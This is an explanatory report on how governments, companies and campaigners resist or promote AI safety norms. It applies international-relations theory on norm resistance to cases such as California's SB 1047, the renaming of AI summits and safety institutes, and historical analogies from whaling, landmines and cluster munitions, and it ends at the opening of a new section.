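# How AI Safety Norms Are Resisted and How Their Advocates Respond

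## What are AI safety norms, and what counts as resisting them?

An AI safety norm is a shared expectation about how people should build, test, release or use artificial intelligence so as to prevent serious harm. Examples are that a company should check a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public, and that a human should keep control over any decision to use lethal force. Those who promote these norms are norm advocates (researchers usually say "norm entrepreneurs"), and those who work to stop, weaken, delay or reverse them are norm resisters. Both groups include governments, companies and campaign groups. This report uses "resister" without implying blame, because some proposed rules are bad and stopping them benefits the public.

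### How a norm differs from a law, a standard and a company policy

The usual definition of a norm comes from the study of international relations. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report general agreement that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, meaning a kind of actor such as a state, a doctor or an AI developer. Because the standard concerns what is appropriate, actors who break a norm meet disapproval, and those who keep it earn praise or, once everyone takes the norm for granted, no reaction. A norm can fit this definition without being good. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slavery and imperialism once rested on norms, and that nobody who promotes a norm thinks it is bad.

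Officials and courts enforce a law whether or not anyone agrees with it, and many norms have no law behind them. A technical standard sets out how to do or measure something. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, describes how an organisation can manage its AI systems, and a firm that ignores it has done nothing wrong unless a law or norm requires firms to follow it. A company policy binds only the firm that chooses to adopt it, and that firm can change it at any time. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which explains how the company handles dangerous capabilities, is a policy, while the expectation that every leading developer should have such a document and follow it is a norm.

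Nobody can observe an expectation directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink infer norms from the justifications people give for departing from them. The United States kept explaining why it needed land mines in South Korea, which they take as evidence that American officials recognised a norm against mines. The same method works for AI companies. In March 2025 Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the short safety report that usually accompanies a release. A Google product director told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and would publish the card later. Google would not have needed to justify the delay if there were no norm of publishing a model card with a release.

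At least five AI safety norms are in open dispute:

- **Testing before release.** Most leading developers accept some testing. The quarrel is over whether outsiders should do it, and whether a bad result should stop the release.
- **Publishing safety plans and test results.** Critics of disclosure point to trade secrets, and to the help that a detailed report might give an attacker.
- **Reporting incidents.** Few people object to the idea. They disagree about what counts as an incident, who should hear of it and how fast.
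- **Human control over the use of force.** States have argued for years over how much human involvement is enough.
- **Stopping.** Some advocates hold that developers should halt before they build systems they cannot control. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the largest models, and no leading company paused.

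### How norms spread, and who the early research left out

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, advocates try to persuade a critical mass of states, largely by renaming and dramatising a problem. If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. Governments now adopt the norm because other governments have, out of a wish for legitimacy, conformity or esteem. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop debating the norm, just as hardly anyone today argues about whether women should vote.

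Women's suffrage is also their best numerical example. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. From studies like this one, they tentatively infer that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. It also matters which states adopt it. A state is "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, so a country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to banning them. For rules on the most powerful AI models, the list of critical states is probably very short, because so few countries host the companies that build them. A treaty signed by a hundred other countries might change little about how anyone trains a model.

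Finnemore and Sikkink state that many norms never reach the tipping point in the life cycle, and they mention the temperance movement, which many of the suffrage campaigners also ran and which failed. But they write little about failure and even less about the people who cause it. Alan Bloomfield (2015) criticised the whole field for this in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*. He argued that scholars had picked cases in which norms changed, usually liberal norms that Western campaigners promoted, and so had studied resistance only where it lost. Their readers were left thinking that resistance generally loses. Bloomfield proposed calling opponents "norm antipreneurs" and giving them the same standing in the analysis as norm entrepreneurs. A later volume that he edited with Shirley Scott, *Norm Antipreneurs and the Politics of Resistance to Global Normative Change*,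 collects cases of resistance, including ones on cluster munitions, climate security and weapons in outer space.

### Four roles in one fight over a bill

Bloomfield places actors on a spectrum according to how much change they will accept. The entrepreneur, at one end, wants a new norm and agrees with fellow advocates about what it should contain. The competitor entrepreneur also wants change but disputes its content. The creative resister does not share the advocates' outlook but accepts some change, from conviction or because events force it, while defending the essentials of the existing order. The antipreneur, at the other end, denies that anything needs to change and does not bargain.

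All four roles appeared in the 2024 debate over a Californian bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of models that cost more than \$100 million to train to write and follow a safety protocol and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Its author, the state senator Scott Wiener, and its co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, were the entrepreneurs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fits the competitor role. It offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it, among other things to prevent the state from penalising a company before any harm had occurred. In a letter opposing the bill, OpenAI accepted that AI needs regulation but argued that the federal government should do it, which looks like creative resistance. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill outright. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had already published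 a clearly antipreneurial manifesto in 2023, in which he listed "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the ideas hostile to progress.

These placements are judgement calls, because the roles describe conduct, which often fits more than one motive. OpenAI's placement is the least certain. If the company wanted a strong federal law, it belongs with Anthropic among the competitors, but if it expected no such law to pass, it was politely defending the status quo. Bloomfield had the same problem with finance after the 2008 crash. Some opponents of regulation went from rejecting all reform to supporting modest reform, and he could not tell whether they had changed their minds or were retreating tactically.

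### Why the defenders start ahead

Bloomfield thinks the two ends of his spectrum are asymmetric. An advocate has to show first that the present arrangement causes a real problem and then that the proposed norm would fix it, while a defender of that arrangement only has to defeat one of these claims.

The easier tactic for a defender is to deny the problem and call the advocates alarmist. This relies on most people's tendency to tolerate an arrangement until it fails catastrophically, an idea Bloomfield takes from the political scientist Jeffrey Legro. The tendency makes persuasion harder for AI safety advocates, who want to prevent the worst harms they have in mind from ever happening and so must ask for change before the event that would normally justify it. If denial fails, the defender attacks the proposed remedy. The old arrangement has money and careers invested in it, while the new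 norm has no track record, so critics can find fault with the norm without proposing anything themselves. Even after a catastrophe, Legro found, an old idea tends to survive unless a credible replacement with some social support is already available.

Institutions add to the advantage that defenders of the status quo already have. A new norm grows stronger each time somebody applies it, and defenders can prevent the first application. For instance, a state can block a test case by withholding consent from the International Court of Justice. Where the rules require consensus or a large majority, a few members can block a change, which makes them what political scientists call veto players. Bloomfield's running example is the "responsibility to protect", the principle that outside states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. In 2007 Ban Ki-moon, then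 the UN Secretary-General, asked for a special adviser on the subject and more money for related work. Opponents fought him in the General Assembly's budget committee, where they could argue about posts and budgets without having to claim that atrocities were acceptable. He did not get what he wanted until 2010.

Bloomfield calls these advantages multipliers of power and does not think them unbeatable. Clifford Bob, a political scientist at Duquesne University, doubts that they distinguish the two sides. *The Global Right Wing and the Clash of World Politics* (2012), his study of international fights over gay rights and gun control, describes opposing networks that each try to make policy and undo the other side's. Both recruit allies, look for friendly venues and smear their rivals. In *Transnationalization of the Culture Wars* (2019), an essay on the same conflicts, Bob observed that social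 conservatives now use the language of rights much as liberals do, to win over supporters and to bring test cases. If Bob is right, resisters have no special tactics, and a list of the ones they use would fit advocates too.

Bloomfield answers that Bob chose issues on which no strong international rule existed, so neither side had an established rule to defend. Bob grants that "changing policy is harder than maintaining the status quo", so their positions are closer than they first appear. The two sides in a dispute over a norm may have the same tactics available, but some tactics work only for the side defending the status quo. A veto over new rules, for example, doesn't help someone who wants a new rule.

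Disputes can also be sorted by their subject. In *Things we lost in the fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) separate arguments about how a norm applies in a particular situation from arguments about whether the norm is valid at all. They argue that only attacks on validity tend to weaken a norm over time. Arguments over application can even strengthen it, because the parties learn what it requires. Google disputed application when it claimed that an "experimental" release needed no model card, without contesting the general duty to publish one, while Andreessen's manifesto attacked validity.

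Bloomfield objects that this is too neat for young norms. An old norm can survive a dispute over one case, but a new one has to be applied in order to become established, and an opponent can hinder that by contesting every application without ever criticizing the principle. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) later partly answered this objection in *International Norm Disputes*. They found that norms stay robust under disputes about application, provided that the dispute does not become permanent. They also found that in their contemporary cases, challengers moved on to attacking a norm's validity when they perceived international institutions as procedurally unfair. An advocate who wins by bending the procedure may therefore provoke a more serious challenge later.

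### The whaling moratorium and its arithmetic

Commercial whaling shows how much what counts as resistance depends on which side of a rule one is on. Governments set up the International Whaling Commission under the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), whose stated aim was to conserve whale stocks and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Catch limits are in an annex called the Schedule. The commission can amend it with the support of three quarters of the members voting, but a government that objects within a fixed period is exempt from the amendment.

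In the 1970s the whaling states were the antipreneurs, and the three-quarters rule protected them. According to Bloomfield, anti-whaling states responded by bringing in new members until the commission had grown from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, and the whalers failed to recruit in response. *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (1995) records that in 1978 the US Secretary of Commerce threatened Chile, South Korea and Peru with a finding that could have led to a ban on their fish exports unless they joined. All three joined, but when the commission voted in 1982 to set commercial catches at zero, Peru and South Korea voted against and Chile abstained.

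The moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, which gave it 78 per cent of the votes cast. If two of the abstainers had voted no, the share would have fallen to 73.5 per cent and the moratorium would have failed.

From then on the same threshold worked for the other side. Bloomfield reckoned in 2015 that with 89 members split evenly, the whaling camp needed "about 45" more supporters to reach 75 per cent. The sum is wrong, and the right figure makes his argument stronger. Half of 89 is 44.5. Add 45 supporters and the whalers have 89.5 votes out of 134, or 66.8 per cent, which is two thirds. For three quarters, with *n* new members who all vote their way, they need

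(44.5 + *n*) / (89 + *n*) = 3/4

and so *n* = 89. In whole countries, that means 87 recruits if they begin with 45 votes and 91 if they begin with 44. The United Nations has 193 member states, so only about 104 remain outside the commission, and the whalers would have to sign up well over four fifths of them. The reason is simple: under a three-quarters rule every firm opponent cancels three supporters. Persuasion costs far less than recruitment, since each convert adds a yes and removes a no, and 22 or 23 converts among the existing members would be enough.

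Whaling states have tried most of the available ways to end the ban. In June 2006, commission members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution that called it "no longer necessary", Herro reported in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*, but a simple majority could not change the Schedule. Japan later proposed letting measures pass by simple majority, Courthouse News reported, but the commission rejected the proposal, and Japan left in 2019. At the commission's 2026 meeting in Hobart, a resolution that opened a path back to commercial whaling never reached a vote, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). Antigua and Barbuda had introduced it and St. Lucia had co-sponsored it, though both had voted for the moratorium in 1982.

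The voting threshold also blocks proposals from conservationists. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026) reported that anti-whaling states again failed to win the majority required for a South Atlantic sanctuary, which they have pursued since the 1990s. The most important recent shift has come from outside the commission, with Iceland planning its own permanent ban, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026).

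The whalers' best argument starts with the 1982 text, in which the commission promised a full assessment of stocks by 1990 and a reconsideration of the zero limit. The commission's Scientific Committee then found that minke whales could sustain some hunting and worked out a procedure for setting quotas. The commission declined to act on it, and in 1993 the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The other side could answer that the convention opens with a history of hunters exhausting one species after another, and that nobody should trust such an industry with a quota. But many anti-whaling governments had by then stopped arguing about stocks, because they thought whaling was wrong however many minke whales there were.

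### What is the status quo in AI?

Bloomfield counts a norm as entrenched if treaties, court rulings or decision procedures embody it, or if states have followed it for a very long time. Most norms for advanced AI meet neither condition. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California and New York passed narrower laws on frontier developers later that year. Developers follow most of their safety practices by custom, and have done so for only a few years.

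Bloomfield advises scholars who find no entrenched status quo to use Bob's model of evenly matched rivals. That model seems right for much of the AI debate, but it is wrong where resisters benefit from entrenched rules and practices that were established for other purposes. In the talks on autonomous weapons, resisters rely on state sovereignty and a consensus rule, both far older than the technology. In domestic politics, they benefit from a long-standing default that lets companies sell most software without asking anyone's permission, which drug companies cannot do with drugs. Nobody adopted that default with advanced AI in mind, but an advocate of testing before release still has to overturn it.

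The speed of AI development further favors those who benefit from current practice, because they gain from any year in which nothing is done. Whale stocks recover over decades, so a lost vote on quotas could be held again with the facts roughly unchanged. AI developers release new models within months of each other, and every release without outside testing adds a precedent for skipping it.

The labels can also switch, as they did for Japan. Once a legislature has enacted an AI safety law, the companies that want to repeal or displace it become the entrepreneurs, in the strict sense, and the law's supporters become the antipreneurs with the vetoes. "Resister" is therefore the safer general word, because it describes an actor's stance towards a particular safety norm and stays accurate when the status quo changes.

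### Telling obstruction from honest disagreement

Motives are hard to prove, but a reader can look for signs of obstruction in an actor's conduct by asking three questions. First, does the actor give the same reasons to legislators, investors and courts? Second, does it disclose what it stands to gain or lose, including whom it pays to argue its case? The tobacco companies failed badly on this second question. Third, will it name a rule it would accept, precisely enough that somebody could take up the offer? An honest opponent may fail one of these tests, but repeatedly failing all three suggests obstruction.

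Japan does reasonably well on the last question, since it offered compromises on coastal whaling. It does badly on the first, because it called its hunts scientific and the International Court of Justice found in 2014 that they were not reasonable in relation to their stated research aims. The questions apply to advocates too, and the governments that would not say what evidence could ever end the whaling moratorium do badly on the last.

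California governor Gavin Newsom's veto of the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024 is a hard case, because a skilled obstructor and a conscientious governor faced with a flawed bill would both have acted as he did. In his veto message, he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill selected models by size and cost when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts to study the matter.

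He did fairly well on disclosure, because he stated in the message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He named no acceptable rule at the time, which counts against him, but a year later he signed SB 53, which is strong evidence that he was not purely obstructing. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

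Newsom does worst on consistency. The central objection in his veto message was that SB 1047 picked out models by size, yet he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of computing power and adds a test of company revenue. SB 53 dropped the duty to be able to shut a model down and most of the liability for harm, which were the parts the industry had fought hardest. Earlier in the month of the veto, at a technology conference in San Francisco, Newsom had spoken of SB 1047's possible "chilling effect", which was probably closer to his real reason. He was bargaining over how strict the norm should be, and he gave the public a better-sounding argument than the one that moved him. On Bloomfield's spectrum, that makes him a competitor entrepreneur, though a late one.

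## How do resisters change what the argument is about, and how have advocates answered?

In his veto message, Newsom shifted the dispute over SB 1047 from how much the state should demand of developers to whether a model's size is a good measure of its danger. This tactic, called reframing, changes which value or problem people think a dispute is about. It suits resisters because far more people will publicly defend jobs, national security or free speech than dangerous products.

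### How labour standards became protectionism

In the 1990s, labour and human rights campaigners wanted world trade rules to protect workers in developing countries. The political scientist Rodger Payne studied why they largely failed, and Bloomfield retells the case in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*. Their opponents, mainly from the developing world, first tied the dispute to two values that most governments already accepted, free trade and opposition to imperialism. They then recast the campaigners' motive, saying that people who claimed to care about workers abroad really wanted "a new form of protectionism" to keep cheap goods out and save jobs at home.

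Once that charge gained acceptance, the campaigners had to prove that they were not protecting their own industries. This is close to impossible, because a sincere labour clause and a protectionist one can have the same wording. At Singapore in 1996, the members of the World Trade Organization rejected "the use of labour standards for protectionist purposes" and left the subject to the International Labour Organization, which cannot impose trade sanctions.

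The objection had some merit, since American unions did stand to gain from more expensive imports. But labour clauses later spread through trade deals between smaller groups of countries. In *EU Bilateral Trade Agreements and the Surprising Rise of Labour Provisions*, Van den Putte and Orbie examined why the European Union's agreements contained more and stronger clauses even after centre-right governments had come to power, and they dismissed protectionism as the reason. According to Wolf, in *The Fight to Globalize Labor*, activists in the United States helped to spread the same core standards by bringing disputes under free trade agreements. The reframing therefore held in the WTO, where developing countries could block a change, but did much worse in bilateral talks, where one side usually had a far larger market, so the argument probably succeeded partly because of the votes behind it.

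### Resisting a norm in its own words

A resister can also argue against complying with a norm without appealing to a rival value. Jennifer Dixon (2017), in *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms*, describes how states use a norm's own content to resist pressure to comply with it. She distinguishes four types of this "rhetorical adaptation". In norm disregard, the state ignores the norm. In norm avoidance, it describes its conduct so that the norm seems not to apply. In norm interpretation, it argues over what the norm's terms require. In norm signalling, it professes support for the norm without necessarily changing anything.

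She traces a sequence of such adaptations in Turkey's account of the Armenian genocide over six decades. For example, the 1948 Genocide Convention makes intent to destroy a group part of the crime, and Turkish officials have argued that the Ottoman government relocated Armenians in wartime without any such intent. This is norm interpretation, because they accept that genocide is a crime but deny that this was genocide.

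*Rhetorical adaptation, normative resistance and international order-making*, a study of China and the responsibility to protect, shows why the method appeals to governments. Chinese diplomats could change the norm's content by tying it to older rules on sovereignty, and still attract less criticism for obstruction. But anyone who endorses a norm in public gives campaigners a statement to quote against them later.

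### Twelve ways to accept a problem and do little about it

The best-known catalogue of reframings comes from climate policy. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) identifies twelve arguments that accept that climate change is a problem but justify doing little about it. It groups them by which of four questions the speaker answers with a no. The last column below adds a counterpart from debates over AI.

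| Question | Discourses of climate delay | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Individualism; whataboutism; the "free rider" excuse | China will build it anyway |
| Are transformative changes necessary? | Technological optimism; fossil fuel solutionism; all talk, little action; no sticks, just carrots | Voluntary commitments are enough |
| Is action desirable, given the costs? | Appeal to social justice; appeal to well-being; policy perfectionism | Rules will keep life-saving tools from patients |
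| Is it still possible to act? | Change is impossible; doomism | Nobody can stop this technology |

"Whataboutism" means pointing to a bigger polluter, as when the British politician Nigel Farage objected to closing smelters in a country that produces 1.8 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. The "free rider" excuse adds the prediction that others will exploit whoever acts first. "Policy perfectionism" means demanding a policy so cautious that it cannot lose any public support. As for the last row, the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a new "common sense" in which the present course of AI looks inevitable, and treats this as a main reason that course is hard to contest.

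Lamb and his co-authors drew the first list from their own expertise, then refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media coverage from four countries. Their method shows that the arguments exist and recur, but does not measure how common they are. They acknowledge that many of the arguments contain partial truths and that people may offer them in good faith.

This concession matters more than they allow, because the list sorts statements regardless of who makes them. Praise for future technology means something different from an oil exporter planning new wells than from a government paying to replace its coal plants. "Small firms can't afford this rule" may come from a start-up with six employees or from a trade body that the largest firms fund. Anyone who uses the list to test honesty will dismiss people with legitimate complaints, so it works better as a set of claims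 to check.

### Counting the arguments in news about AI

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to measure how often such arguments appear in AI policy. Their wider subject is regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Seven experts met weekly for ten months, read about the tobacco, oil and drug industries, and drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

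- **Direct influence on policy** has four mechanisms, among them lobbying and political contributions.
- **Conflicting involvement** has three, including the revolving door between government and companies.
- **Market influence** has four, such as setting standards in an industry consortium.
- **Elusion of law** has six, from reading a law conveniently to bribery.
- **Epistemic and discourse influence** has ten, among them hype, research funding, playing down harms and governments' adoption of the industry's framing.

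Pairs of annotators then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They took 25 at random from a collection that the researchers had built up themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the first three international AI summits, the first of which overlapped with the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The annotators recorded 249 instances and found none in only 11 articles, all from Reuters. In 49 articles they also found at least one narrative that, in their view, served to justify capture. "National interest", which includes talk of an AI race, came third, between red tape and competitiveness. The other leading narratives appeared this often:

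| Narrative | Researchers' own collection (25) | Reuters (75) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% | 16% |
| Red tape | 28% | 11% | 15% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% | 12% |
| Inconsistent rules | 12% | 5% | 7% |

"Inconsistent rules" covers the complaint about a "patchwork" of laws, which matters most in the American fight over state legislation.

The two samples differ so much that the totals may be misleading. Each narrative appeared roughly two to three times as often in the articles the researchers had collected themselves as in the Reuters reports, and lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the collected articles but 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. The Reuters figures are the better guide, although the team kept only headlines with words such as "regulat", "antitrust", "OpenAI" or "Musk" and then chose the relevant ones by hand.

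The coding was also shaky. Before discussing their disagreements, the two annotators had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, with partial overlap in 44 and none in 35. They reasonably settled the differences by discussion, but another pair might well arrive at a number quite different from 249. Birhane and her colleagues say the results cannot show whether any of these mechanisms changed a regulation.

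Calling these narratives justifications for capture is a deeper problem, because the count would include an economist who sincerely expects a rule to slow research. The figures measure how often journalists reported the arguments, not how often the arguments were wrong. The most suggestive result is that in eight of the twelve articles with the competitiveness narrative, the annotators also marked a government as adopting the industry's framing. Twelve articles are very few, but the result fits what AI Now describes as a total reversal in the American federal stance and a growing regulatory chill in the EU, and by 2025 ministers were often arguing against AI rules themselves.

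### The race with China

The claim that safety rules would hand the lead to China adds a military threat to Lamb's "free rider" excuse. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a nation must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race. The claim completes all three steps of reframing at once. It replaces safety with national security as the value in question, casts the advocate as someone who would let a rival win, and makes anyone proposing a rule prove that it will not slow the country down. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

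The United States and China are rivals in AI. Both governments treat it as militarily important, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China for that reason. If one country slowed its developers while a less careful rival took the lead, the world might end up less safe. This is a serious objection to a unilateral pause, but a much weaker one to a duty to report incidents, which would not delay development.

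Testing before release falls in between. According to Techdirt, which quoted Axios, the Trump White House planned to let developers voluntarily submit new models up to 30 days before release. If a 30-day review were compulsory and American companies led by six months, their public releases would lose a sixth of that lead. The loss would not grow from one model to the next, because a developer can build the next model while reviewers examine the last. Whether 30 days is too long depends on what the reviewers might find, and calling AI development a "race" does not help anyone decide that.

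China regulates its AI developers, though the argument also tends to assume that it doesn't. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many chatbots to the public. Much of that assessment concerns political content, so it isn't a template for a safety regime, but it shows that a country can check models before release and still compete. Some dangers are also domestic. If a model could help an American user make a pathogen, testing it would protect Americans whatever China did.

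### From "safety" to "action", "impact" and "security"

Britain called the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on the risks of the most advanced models. At Seoul in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. France then named its meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit. Vance made the change explicit there when he opened his remarks by saying he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. India held the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

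At Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. The change left that summit devoted largely to investment and adoption, which made it a poor occasion for examining the frameworks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called Paris a missed opportunity.

But the new names also reflected which countries took part. About sixty countries signed the Paris statement, twice as many as at Bletchley. Most of them host no leading developer, and they reasonably care about access to the technology, jobs, and whether models work in their languages. A year before Paris, Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, had complained that governments and corporations dominated the discussion of safety, and that this discussion could give exploitative systems "a veneer of safety". Such a critic would see the wider agenda as undoing an earlier reframing. The disagreement between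 countries also didn't match the change in names. Britain and the United States both refused to sign in Paris, and one of Britain's stated reasons was that the statement didn't address national security in enough depth.

Both countries then renamed their testing bodies. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would not work on bias or free speech and would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which had been central to its work from the start. The change narrowed the institute's remit, and may have protected the rest of its work from accusations of policing speech. It did not make the institute more open. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, cite reporting that the institute often publishes neither its results nor whether companies acted on them.

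The American change went further. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, claimed that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, a clear example of recasting a motive. The centre kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also gained the job of guarding American companies against "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments, which would have been hard to justify under the old name. The White House's later plan for voluntary reviews suggests that the administration still wanted to see models before release. However, officials did not intend to publish the framework, so outsiders would have had no standard for judging a review.

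Germany has not yet settled the same choice. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that the most consequential open question about the country's planned AI institute is its scope. The government's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, but the unit that will grow into the institute is due to cover both "security" and "safety".

### When safety is the argument against oversight

Resisters can keep using the language of safety. Yew and Judge argue that companies can use safety work itself to steer governments towards self-regulation. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to leave a wildfire no fuel. Their clearest example is model evaluations, the tests of what a model can do. Companies present these tests in their safety frameworks as rigorous enough to trigger protective measures at the right moment, but in letters to governments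 they describe the science of testing as "nascent". In its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic gave this as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A company can then defend its own policy by relying on tests whose immaturity it cites when opposing a binding one.

Yew and Judge make similar points about open release and about alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as intended. Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software from the AI Act because of its importance to innovation, and the final text exempts many open-source systems. The European Parliament's archive unit said that Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges its own outputs against written principles, "ensures" that the AI follows the rules. Yew and Judge worry that such language lets a training method substitute for human oversight.

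They don't claim that any of these techniques fail to protect people. Their evidence is about what the techniques can do for a company politically, and it doesn't establish why the company adopted them or whether they changed a law. For instance, the open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems, so Google got less than it asked for. And in August 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed the costs, an odd thing for a company to write if it wanted no binding law. The two statements about testing can also both be true, because a test may be good enough to guide a cautious company and still too crude to decide a court case. The inconsistency becomes suspicious when a company keeps saying that tests are immature and never describes one that would be mature enough.

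### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

The opposite accusation is that big developers want regulation because it would cripple their smaller rivals. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for such regulation. Two years later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Birhane and her colleagues use "capture" mostly to describe what companies do when they resist regulation.

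The economics behind the charge are sound. A compliance team that costs \$2 million a year takes 20 per cent of revenue at a firm earning \$10 million, but 0.02 per cent at a firm earning \$10 billion. Legislators can ease the burden on smaller firms with thresholds, such as the minimum training cost in SB 1047. Thresholds do less to protect open release. No developer can recall a model once others have copied it, so a duty to keep control of every copy would favour companies that never release copies.

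The charge is weaker as an account of motives, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047. Even a correct guess about motive would not show whether a rule is good. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, and its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Leading health groups backed the bill anyway because they judged that the public would gain even if Philip Morris did too.

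### Changing the subject back: landmines

Advocates also change what the argument is about. At the start of the 1990s, most governments treated anti-personnel mines as one useful weapon among many and left decisions about them to their armies. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the Red Cross talked instead about farmers and children losing their legs years after a war had ended. Richard Price, in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), argues that the campaign shifted the burden of proof, so that governments had to explain why they still needed the weapon. The Red Cross also answered the military argument directly. In 1996 it published a study in which a retired British brigadier, supported by dozens of other officers, concluded that the mines' limited military usefulness did not justify their human cost. A treaty banning the mines followed in 1997.

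The campaign had several advantages. The victims were numerous and easy to photograph, the demand fitted in one sentence, and most armies could do without mines. The reframing achieved less where mines seemed more valuable, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. The effect of the reframing can also fade. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, began leaving the treaty, saying they might need mines to defend themselves.

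AI safety advocates have achieved something comparable on one subject, harm to children. In 2025, parents told the US Senate about teenagers who had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. That October, Newsom signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. As with mines, the victims were identifiable and the demand was modest. Campaigners against catastrophic risk have neither advantage, because the victims are hypothetical and the remedy may involve holding back a company's most valuable product.

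### Holding resisters to their own words

Rhetorical entrapment means holding an actor to its own public statements, so that it loses credibility if it keeps resisting. In *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), Margarita Petrova uses the idea to explain how Britain went from obstructing a ban on cluster munitions to championing one. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and any bombs that fail to explode act much like landmines.

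In February 2007 Britain joined a declaration against cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians, and a month later it gave up its older types. It kept others, including the M85, a shell-delivered bomblet designed to destroy itself if it failed to go off. Officials presented the M85 as the responsible kind, with a failure rate of about one per cent. They thereby accepted that harm to civilians was the right test, and gave a figure that others could check. Researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, examined M85 strikes in southern Lebanon and in late 2007 reported a failure rate of around ten per cent.

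The government now had to give up either its weapon or its argument. Retired British generals publicly called for a ban, and in May 2008, while negotiators were meeting in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown overruled the military's objections and gave up the M85 as well. Petrova's other mechanism, "normative enticement", also mattered, because besides avoiding shame, Brown could win praise as the leader who had secured the treaty. Entrapment worked because Britain had made a claim that could be checked, independent experts had access to the evidence, and the government cared about who was watching.

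Advocates have tried the same approach on AI companies, with modest results. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate committee an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Critics pointed out the contrast, but OpenAI suffered no obvious consequences. The senators who mattered most in 2025 did not want to hold Altman to his earlier position, and he could reply that circumstances had changed.

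Critics did somewhat better over the missing model card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had publicly promised to report on its significant models, so critics could quote a definite commitment, and anyone could see that the report was missing. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its promise, but the card already existed by then, so the most they could achieve was an earlier one for the next release. Britain gave up a weapon because Norwegian researchers could walk through the fields in Lebanon and count the duds. Outsiders can likewise check whether a safety report has appeared, but they usually need the developer's permission to check its claims about a model.

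## How are scientific doubt and technical complexity used against rules, and what has overcome them?

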